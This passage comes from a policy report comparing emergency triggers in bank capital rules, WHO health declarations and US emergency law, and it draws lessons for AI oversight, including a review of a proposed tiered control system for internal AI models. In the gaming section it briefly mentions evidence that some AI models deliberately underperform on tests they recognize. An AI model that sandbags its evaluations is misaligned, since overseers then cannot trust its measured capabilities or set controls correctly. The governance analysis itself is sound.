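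Congress has already tried to establish a trigger that takes effect sooner. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it required the Federal Reserve to set standards for early intervention using a range of forward-looking measures. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. The Act also created a still-unused power to wind up large financial firms.

### The countercyclical buffer

Banks can look strongest just before a crisis, when credit is growing quickly and few borrowers have defaulted. The countercyclical buffer, introduced with Basel III after the 2008 crisis, is meant to make banks build up capital during a boom so that they can absorb losses and keep lending when the boom ends.

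Its main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate the gap, an authority divides what households and businesses owe by the size of the economy and subtracts the long-term trend in that ratio. If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) recommends no buffer when the gap is below 2 points and a buffer of 2.5% when it is above 10. In between,

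buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 therefore gives 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. Banks normally have a year to comply with an increase, while a cut can take effect at once.

The buffer works by guided discretion, so authorities can set a different rate from the one the formula gives. Wezel (2019) offers some grounds for doing so in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, arguing that the gap is not always the best indicator for ensuring that banks can cover unusually large loan losses.

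For most of the 2010s, the usual rate was zero. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) noted that until February 2019, Slovakia (1.25%) and Lithuania (0.5%) were the only euro area countries with a positive rate in force. Several others had announced increases by then, but because of the one-year delay, these were only beginning to take effect.

This is partly because a credit boom raises the trend, which then falls slowly. Suppose credit reaches 200% of GDP, raising the trend to 180%, and then falls to 160%. The gap is now −20 points. If the trend stayed at 180%, credit would have to rise by more than 22 points before the formula recommended any buffer. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, published by the International Monetary Fund, says that gaps can stay negative for long periods and that many countries had no buffer to release when COVID-19 arrived.

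Countries that did have a countercyclical capital buffer cut it in March 2020. Britain went from 1% to zero and Sweden from 2.5% to zero. The Bank of England said its cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, but that was an estimate of what banks could lend, not what they did lend. Governments were guaranteeing loans at the same time and central banks were providing cheap funding, so it is hard to tell how much difference the cuts made.

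The pandemic also showed that a country can need a buffer without having had a credit boom. Many authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, typically between 0.5% and 2%, which banks must meet in normal times. In late 2025 the buffer was 2.5% in Norway and Denmark, 2% in Britain and Sweden, 1% in France and 0.75% in Germany. The United States has never raised its buffer above zero. Authorities that adopt a positive neutral rate largely abandon the trigger for building the buffer but keep a discretionary trigger for releasing it.

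### Were officials reluctant to act?

*Inaction in Macro-prudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019) describes "inaction bias" as the supposed tendency of authorities to favor inaction when they consider using tools like the buffer. Authorities have an incentive not to act because raising the buffer annoys banks and borrowers now, while the benefit may come years later and nobody will notice if it prevents a crisis.

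Where the credit-to-GDP gap was negative in the 2010s, the formula recommended a countercyclical buffer rate of zero, so a zero rate in those cases doesn't prove inaction bias. Officials could have set it because they followed a poor indicator or because they wanted to avoid an unpopular decision.

*How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) found that the credit gap was not crucial to authorities' decisions about the buffer. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) found that European authorities followed neither the Basel formula nor the other indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. The rates they set were explained mainly by whether the authority had adopted a positive neutral rate and how the country funds bank supervision.

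These results show that authorities use their discretion freely, but they are not clear evidence of inaction bias, since an authority that sets a buffer of 1% when the formula gives zero is ignoring the guide to do more. The link with funding is more worrying, because how a supervisor is funded has no obvious bearing on how much capital banks need.

Döme and Sigmund calculate that if authorities had simply followed the formula before the crisis of 2007–2008, European banks would have built up enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments spent stabilizing them. This estimate probably overstates how well the formula would have worked. The Basel Committee published it in 2010, with the benefit of hindsight, and a binding formula would have given banks a strong reason to find ways around it.

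Banks respond to the buffer in ways other than raising capital. Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026) found in *Banks and capital requirements* that when a country raises its buffer, banks buy more credit default swaps on loans to companies there. A credit default swap pays out if the borrower defaults, so it can reduce a bank's risk and the capital it has to hold. But the risk passes to whoever sold the swap. The system may be safer if the seller is a well-funded insurer, but if the seller is another fragile institution, the regulator has achieved much less than the official rate suggests.

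### A buffer for AI

In July 2026, Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley proposed a similar system for AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. The paper deals with models that companies use internally, because companies often use their most capable models before releasing them and most regulation applies only on release. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches. Three metrics would determine how tightly a company had to control each model.

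Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

C × A × R,

where C is the computation used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 representing the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses, with more weight for independent testers and for testers with fuller access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it long tasks.

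In an appendix, Mehta scores an imaginary Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The best estimate of its autonomy is 0.70 and of its reach 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so Mehta uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the partial disclosure moves the model into the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵.

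Model X has had 1,680 hours of testing, but most of them count for little.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 counted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and scores 0.62, so it fails both tests. The company must restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to a software pipeline that feeds other products, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta stresses that all these thresholds are illustrative.

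The weights strongly affect the total, and they may give companies the wrong incentives. If the company gave every tester full access, the total would rise only to 720 hours. It could instead reach 1,000 by adding about 1,370 hours of testing by its own staff, which eight people could do in roughly a month. For a large AI company, that would probably be much easier than opening the model to outsiders. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work, which would help, but somebody would have to judge what counts as repetition.

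Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to track the industry as a whole, filling the role of the credit-to-GDP gap. It would measure how fast the leading companies' total Compute-at-Risk score is rising, along with progress on standard tests and any crossings of dangerous-capability thresholds. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose its own buffer.

Using relative scores for autonomy and reach in this index would make it understate the kind of industry-wide surge that Mehta most wants to detect, unless the other inputs reflected it. If every company's models become more autonomous at the same pace, no model's A changes, and the main part of the index rises only as fast as computation does. A model's score could also fall just because a competitor advanced. Suppose a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it. If A scales in proportion,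 Model X's upper estimate drops from 0.85 to 0.425, its score drops to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it leaves the strictest tier although nobody has made it safer.

Guided discretion has its own poor record in banking, where authorities often disregarded the published guide. Mehta accepts that the index would not make the decision, and says it is meant to force a public, reasoned one. Basel at least gave authorities a formula that turned the gap into a recommended rate, so outsiders could see how far the authorities had departed from it. Mehta offers no such formula for AI. But he adds a harder trigger alongside the index, under which controls would tighten at once if a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance. This is closer to prompt corrective action, and it seems the better part of the design.

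### Gaming the metrics

Mehta considers gaming the most important way the system could fail, and borrows a remedy from banking. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and they have an incentive to choose assumptions that make the risk look small. The latest Basel rules limit this with an output floor, which requires a bank to use a figure of at least 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With an 8% capital requirement, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion.

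For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. Publishing both scores is a good idea, because auditors could investigate any large difference. But a floor is only as reliable as the standard method used to set it. Bank regulators can use long records of defaults to judge how risky a mortgage is, and nobody has comparable records for AI autonomy. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately do worse on tests they recognize, a problem bank auditors don't have with mortgages.

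### Where the comparison with banking fails

Mehta acknowledges four differences between banking and AI. Auditors cannot check an AI system's capability on a balance sheet. Investors and lenders continually reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for an AI company. AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last for years, so supervisors have less time to think. And if the buffers fail, there is no equivalent of a central bank to end the crisis with emergency loans.

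He also anticipates a reviewer's objection that, without these supports, the metrics could give a false impression of rigor and safety. He answers that he borrows the function of the banking rules, not their exact form, and that the metrics are a first attempt for pilot exercises to calibrate or refute.

The first half of this answer does not help much, because the function itself is in doubt. When a capital ratio works, it does so because capital absorbs losses. A thousand hours of testing may reveal a fault, but they absorb no losses if the model later causes harm. Nor can a company draw on those hours in a crisis, as banks are meant to do with the countercyclical buffer.

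The promise to test the metrics is more persuasive, but the planned exercises would mostly test the reporting system. They would simulate events such as a theft or a sudden advance at several companies, and measure how quickly people sorted the reports, applied fixes and disclosed what had happened. They could not show whether models with high scores are more dangerous than models with low ones. GAO could check the capital ratio against 295 bank failures, and even then it took a crisis to show how late the ratio moved.

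The proposal would also begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the US agencies Mehta has in mind can currently require companies to report AI incidents or punish those that do not. This may be a sensible way to gather data, but a voluntary scheme would lack the legal duty to act that made prompt corrective action different from ordinary supervision.

### What would carry over to AI

Legislators could copy the procedures of prompt corrective action without finding an AI equivalent of capital. They could require an official who decides not to act to give written reasons, get a second agency to agree and renew the decision every 90 days. The prompt corrective action law also requires an inspector general to investigate whenever a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, and a similar duty after serious AI incidents would help correct poor indicators. Legislators could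 also follow the example of the positive neutral rate by keeping some safeguards in place at all times instead of waiting for a signal. AI triggers would need shorter deadlines and could not rely as heavily on a single number.

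## The World Health Organization's global health alarm

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the health agency of the United Nations. Its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern," the formal alarm for outbreaks that may cross borders. This trigger is discretionary because one person decides whether to use it. Unlike the bank capital rules, it creates very few binding duties. Critics called the 2009 influenza declaration a false alarm, and the 2014 Ebola declaration came months late. The COVID-19 declaration came fairly promptly, but many governments did little in response for weeks.

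### Two triggers

The power comes from the International Health Regulations, which legally bind 197 parties. Countries rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2003. They contain two triggers, one for governments and one for the Director-General.

The first obliges a country to tell WHO about a worrying event. National officials must assess urgent reports within 48 hours, using a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the regulations that asks four questions:

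1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. Suppose a hospital finds several patients with severe pneumonia whose cause no test can identify. The illness is serious and the cause is unexpected, so the country must notify WHO, even if nobody knows whether the patients can infect others. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, a single case is enough.

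WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the country refuses WHO's help, WHO can share what it knows with other governments. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which sets out recent changes to the regulations, shows that countries changed "may" to "should" in this provision, though only for risks large enough to justify it.

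The second trigger is the declaration itself. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the affected country and an emergency committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision. There is no threshold, such as a number of cases or countries, so outsiders have no published indicator to tell them whether a declaration is overdue.

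### What a declaration requires

After a declaration, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice." The declaration also lets WHO share the affected country's reports with all other governments, which the regulations otherwise restrict, and it helps attract money and attention.

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) includes recommendations issued during an Ebola epidemic. WHO advised the affected countries to screen departing travelers, monitor patients' contacts for 21 days and, where appropriate, declare emergencies under their own laws. It asked every country for quarterly progress reports. Governments face no penalty for ignoring these recommendations.

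Governments may also do more than WHO recommends. If they turn travelers away or delay them by more than 24 hours, they must generally explain their reasons to WHO within 48 hours of imposing the measure and review it within three months. WHO can ask them to reconsider but cannot require them to.

Under the exit rule, temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. Yet the emergency WHO declared over polio in May 2014 was still in force in 2025, after dozens of renewals. An expiry date does little to end an emergency if the same person can keep extending it and nobody enforces the final limit.

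### COVID-19, January to March 2020

WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on December 31, 2019, when its office in China noticed a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website.

| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| January 3 | China tells WHO of 44 cases |
| January 5 | WHO alerts all its member countries |
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
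| January 13 | Thailand reports the first case outside China |
| January 20 | China confirms that people are infecting one another |
| January 22 | The emergency committee meets and splits |
| January 23 | China locks down Wuhan; the committee splits again |
| January 30 | The Director-General declares an emergency |
| January 31 | The United States announces an entry ban on most foreigners who have recently been in China |
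| March 11 | The Director-General calls the outbreak a pandemic |

The committee's chairman, Didier Houssin, said that its members were about evenly divided at the January 22 meeting. According to WHO's account of the next day's meeting, several members still thought it too early to declare an emergency because of the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature," which meant they could recommend only a full alarm or none. There were still only a few cases abroad. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus could have declared an emergency anyway but chose to wait. A week later, there were 98 cases in 18 other countries, the virus had spread from person to person in four of them, and the committee agreed to a declaration.

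The fullest inquiry came from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros set up at the request of WHO's members. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led it. In May 2021 the panel concluded that Tedros could have declared the emergency on January 22. It was harsher about what happened next, when many countries chose to wait and see. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" in which they could have tested, traced contacts and bought equipment.

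The eight days lost in January therefore look less important than the 41 days between the declaration and March 11, when Tedros first used the word "pandemic." By then there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, and he complained of "alarming levels of inaction." The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations, but many governments introduced strict measures within days.

The timing makes it hard to establish that WHO simply used the wrong word in January, because Italy had already locked down the whole country on March 9, and other governments could see its hospitals filling up. The content of the January declaration may also have mattered. Tedros praised China's response and advised against limits on travel and trade, so a health minister could reasonably have concluded that the outbreak was under control.

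Some governments did not need the alarm. Taiwan, which is not a member of WHO, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on December 31. It had suffered badly from SARS and had plans ready. Governments without such plans could easily acknowledge the declaration and do nothing, because it required no specific action.

### A false alarm in 2009 and a miss in 2014

WHO made its first declaration on April 25, 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus that had caused severe illness in Mexico. On June 11 it raised its alert to the top of a separate six-step scale for influenza pandemics. That scale measured how widely a virus had spread but not how ill it made people, and this virus turned out to be mild in most patients.

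The top step was expensive for some European governments, which had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. A Council of Europe inquiry accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and journalists reported that some experts who had advised WHO on pandemic planning had ties to drug companies. WHO had kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret, which made the suspicions harder to answer.

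Calling 2009 a false alarm is too simple. An independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, though it criticized WHO's secrecy and its failure to take severity into account. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many times the laboratory-confirmed number. In April nobody knew how severe the virus would be, so by the cost-loss rule the first declaration was probably justified. The June step is harder to defend because it committed governments to large purchases after the virus had begun to look milder.

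The alarm clearly came too late in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Guinea reported the outbreak in March, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, after more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

Some observers suspect that the criticism over influenza had made WHO timid, which would fit the idea that false alarms make officials reluctant to use a power again. But internal documents obtained by the Associated Press suggest other reasons for the delay. Senior officials had worried that a declaration might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. A review panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, called the delay unjustifiable. It also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed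 travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, so the fear of economic damage had some basis.

The next table compares the speed of five declarations. It is only a rough guide, since an outbreak can spread for weeks before anyone reports it.

| Outbreak | Reported to WHO or announced | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 18, 2009 | April 25, 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 |
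| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | May 7, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | 77 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 15, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 2 |

### Mpox and the divided committee

Mpox is a viral disease that causes fever and a painful rash. In 2022 it spread through dozens of countries where it had been rare, mainly among men who have sex with men. The emergency committee advised against a declaration in June, and in July it split, with nine members against and six in favor. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's agreement.

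Both sides had sensible arguments. Opponents pointed out that few patients had died, that the disease was mostly confined to one group, and that a declaration might stigmatize that group. Supporters thought the world still had a chance to stop the virus from becoming established in new countries. Cases fell sharply after the summer, probably because men at risk changed their behavior and got vaccinated, so even in hindsight it is hard to say how much the declaration contributed.

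WHO ended that emergency in May 2023 and declared a second one in August 2024, after a new variant began spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, Cullinan (2026) reports the Independent Panel's criticism of the period between the two emergencies. Wealthy countries received vaccines after the first declaration, while Congo, at the center of the epidemic, had none. By 2023, cases there were rising and transmission patterns were changing. Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's October 2026 report on mpox, said that "nobody was really listening until August 2024."

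The second declaration did help change this. The first vaccines reached Congo about three weeks later, which is evidence that these alarms can accomplish something. But the virus had been known for over 50 years. Clark told Cullinan and other reporters that once WHO declares an emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people." She wants steady spending on local clinics and disease surveillance instead of repeated scrambles. Her argument applies to any standby power that can be used only once a danger is extraordinary, because such a trigger cannot replace ordinary prevention.

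### How consistently have committees applied the criteria?

Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020) examined 66 emergency committee statements covering nine outbreaks. They found that the committees often interpreted the three criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and failed to explain which ones an event had met. The published statements may leave out some of the committees' reasoning, but other governments have only these statements to rely on.

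The Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 shows the problem. The committee advised against a declaration three times. The third time was in June 2019, after infected people had crossed into Uganda and the disease had thus spread internationally. The committee's acting chairman, Preben Aavitsland, said there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, since other countries might close their borders. That judgment may have been wise, but it concerned the effects of declaring an emergency, which are not part of the definition of one. WHO declared the emergency a month later, after a case appeared in the city of Goma.

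National officials, by contrast, seem to err toward over-reporting when they use the four questions. Thomas Haustein and colleagues (2011) gave ten invented events to the offices that report to WHO and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. Typically about 80% of the offices agreed on the events that the experts thought notifiable, but only about half agreed on the others, and the rest would have notified WHO unnecessarily. This is a reasonable bias for a first report, because an unnecessary notification does little harm. But the exercise could not measure how willing governments are to report a real outbreak, because reporting an invented one put no trade or tourism at risk.

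### The new "pandemic emergency" level

Ebola and COVID-19 each led people to propose an intermediate alarm that WHO could raise before an event became a full emergency. When countries negotiated amendments to the regulations, they considered such an "early action alert" but rejected it and added a higher level of alarm instead.

Under the amendments that countries adopted on June 1, 2024, a pandemic emergency is an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four further conditions:

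- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The phrase "high risk" lets the Director-General act on a forecast, but the committee that hesitated in January 2020 would probably have hesitated over these conditions too. The higher level may even lead governments to take the ordinary alarm less seriously, since it is now only the second-highest.

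Neither level lets WHO give orders to governments, but the amendments require it to work on removing barriers to medicines and vaccines during an emergency. A separate Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would attach firmer commitments to the new level. Manufacturers that joined the agreement's system for sharing dangerous germs would sign contracts to offer WHO a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation. The agreement needed a further annex and 60 ratifications before it could take effect.

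The amendments to the regulations entered into force on September 19, 2025, but not for the eleven countries that rejected them, which include the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their objections once they had it.

The United States objected to the amendments on political grounds. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department (HHS), said that the amendments would let WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit." This is wrong, as experts explained in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025). The British health minister Ashley Dalton also denied it in *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025), saying that nobody had proposed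 such powers during the negotiations. The episode suggests that a weak standby power can provoke nearly as much resistance as a strong one. It also means that a future Director-General may declare a pandemic emergency that some large countries do not legally recognize.

### A fast alarm in 2026

On May 15, 2026, Congo announced an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare kind of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared an international emergency two days later. He told reporters that he was the first Director-General to do so before convening the committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him.

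WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains how the event met each criterion, which many earlier statements did not do. Congo's Ituri province had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, but it had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak. Two travelers from Congo had fallen ill in Uganda's capital, Kampala, so the virus had already crossed a border. Tedros decided that this was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed.

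The declaration was fast, but Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, an article for Health Policy Watch, reported WHO's view that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. Fighting in the province had driven more than 100,000 people from their homes, and the early symptoms looked like malaria or typhoid. Health workers tested samples, but the usual test was designed for the more common Zaire strain and could not detect this one. The only laboratory in Congo that could was 1,700 kilometers away. The usual test gave false reassurance because it measured something else, much as Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio concealed its losses.

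US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing." Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own surveillance and does not replace it. The regulations do limit WHO to this supporting role, which is their main weakness.

By August the outbreak was the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, with nearly 5,000 infections and more than 2,300 deaths. Tedros told the committee that the epidemic "had a big head start, and we are still playing catch-up," according to Xinhua's *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread* (2026). WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces by mid-November. Later that month, it updated its recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

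Uganda did far better under the same declaration. It had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths before WHO and Africa's public health agency recognized the end of its outbreak on August 27. The comparison is not a fair test of the two governments, because Uganda received a few infected travelers and had no war in the affected area. But it suggests that a country's ability to find and isolate patients matters much more than how quickly WHO declares an emergency.

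### When reporting brings penalties

In its May declaration, WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because these measures "have no basis in science" and push people toward unmonitored crossings. The United States nevertheless barred citizens of Congo and Uganda, among others. In June, the United States also urged European governments to impose restrictions to protect the soccer World Cup, according to The Straits Times' *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup* (2026).

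Tedros objected during a visit to Kampala that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions harmed its economy while doing little to stop the disease (allAfrica's *Uganda*, 2026). South Africa had made a similar complaint in November 2021, when other countries suspended flights within days of its report on the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Its scientists had found the variant quickly because they were skilled at looking for new variants.

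WHO's position on borders is probably too sweeping. In October 2026, Uganda barred transit passengers who had been in Congo (Xinhua, *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting*, 2026), after two infected travelers passed through on their way to Kenya and Nigeria. Its government has a good record of containing the disease and evidently thought the measure useful. But even a restriction that works punishes the country that reported the outbreak. A government that expects to lose tourists and exports has a reason to delay testing or to describe the first cases as something else. The regulations give it very little in return for honesty and impose no fine for concealment.

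### What would carry over to AI

The COVID-19 record suggests that any AI alarm should trigger at least one specific duty, such as a deadline for companies to check their own models for the same fault. An intermediate level would also help officials who are worried but not yet sure, as the committee was in January 2020. People drafting international criteria for AI incidents would, like WHO, have no power over governments, but a national regulator can inspect companies and fine them for hiding an incident. It should make companies worse off for hiding an incident than for reporting it, or they will have the same reason to stay quiet as governments do during an outbreak. Like WHO, it should also be able to act on outside reports, since an AI company's employees or customers may notice a problem before the company admits it. The four questions would need replacing, because an AI model can cause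 harm in many countries at once without spreading from one to the next.

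## Emergency declarations in United States law

Unlike a WHO declaration, which obliges governments to do very little, a US declaration of national emergency gives the president access to more than a hundred legal powers, and the president alone decides what counts as an emergency. Because this trigger is so easy to use, the usual problem is overuse rather than missed emergencies. Presidents have used emergency powers when there was little danger, or to do things Congress had refused to approve, and some emergencies have lasted for decades. In February 2020, however, a health declaration meant to speed up COVID-19 testing helped slow it down.

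### The National Emergencies Act

In 1976 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in effect, one of them since 1933, according to Healy (2024). Congress passed the National Emergencies Act that year to bring emergency powers back under its control.

Under the National Emergencies Act, the president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the president must also name the laws he plans to use, and that the emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, pointed out in an interview carried by KTTZ (2025) that the Act does not define an emergency or set any criteria for one. By contrast, a British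 water company can ban the use of garden hoses only if it thinks it faces a serious shortage.

The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018, updated periodically) lists 137 powers that the president can activate alone and 13 more that need Congress. They cover troop deployments, the seizure of private property and the dumping of infectious medical waste at sea (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some have further conditions, but nearly 100 have no meaningful ones beyond the declaration itself (Diamond, *One Emergency After Another*, 2026), so the president's signature is their only trigger.

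The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* (Elena Chachko, Notice & Comment) puts the number still in force at 54, up from 30 in 2013. The Brennan Center dates the oldest, over Iran, to November 14, 1979. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which presidents have renewed 25 years in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

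Most of these 54 emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers. The main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), applies only during a declared emergency, so presidents renew the emergency to keep the sanctions. The sanctions may be sensible policy, even though the term "emergency" is misleading.

Domestic uses are more worrying, and they are growing. Chachko counts 16 declarations in the last 15 years that dealt with domestic or mixed concerns such as immigration and industrial policy, including 13 in the last five years. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 in the first 17 months of Trump's second term.

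In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had repeatedly declined to fund. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and quotes Trump as saying, "I didn't need to do this." In January 2025 he declared an energy emergency, claiming that the country produced too little energy. Diamond reports that agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration was trying to stop new wind farms. Opposing new wind farms is hard to reconcile with the claimed shortage.

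These cases do not fit the cost-loss rule, which assumes that an official wants to avoid harm but may misjudge the danger. A better indicator would help such an official, but it would not restrain a president who uses an emergency power because it is quicker than persuading Congress.

### How Congress lost its veto

Under a law Congress passed in 1976, a majority of both houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

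In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional. The House of Representatives had used a similar veto to overturn a decision allowing Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

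If every member votes, overriding a president's veto of a resolution to end an emergency takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so either 146 representatives or 34 senators can keep the emergency in force. Early in 2019, the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the border emergency. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

The COVID-19 emergency is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that ended by joint resolution of Congress. President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

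The yearly expiry has done little better. Four declarations on the list, including one over the 2009 influenza pandemic, appear to have lapsed because no president renewed or ended them. An emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had been issued early, and the president then renewed it despite the lapse. Expiry ends powers that nobody wants any more, but it restrains a president no better than it restrained WHO's Director-General over polio.

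### Health declarations

Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the secretary of health and human services can declare a public health emergency after consulting health officials as needed. The declaration lets the department spend emergency money and, if the president has also declared an emergency, waive many of the rules that hospitals must follow to be paid by federal insurance programs. It lasts 90 days, but the secretary can renew it without limit. The department declared an emergency over opioids in October 2017 and was still renewing it in 2025.

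Emergency use authorization, under a different law, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow medical products that it has not approved in the ordinary way. The process has three steps:

1. The secretary finds that there is an emergency, or significant potential for one, involving a dangerous agent such as a virus.
2. The secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product, such as tests or vaccines.
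3. The FDA authorizes individual products. It must have reason to believe that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative.

The FDA can issue an emergency authorization for a product that "may be effective." This is a much lower standard than it normally applies, so a product can reach patients months or years sooner. The declaration that allows these authorizations has no 90-day limit and lasts until the health secretary ends it. When the general health emergency over COVID-19 expired in May 2023, the emergency authorizations stayed in force.

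### The testing failure of February 2020

Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, a day after WHO declared an international one. On February 4 he made the separate declaration for tests, and the same day the FDA authorized a test that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had designed. The CDC began sending kits to state laboratories.

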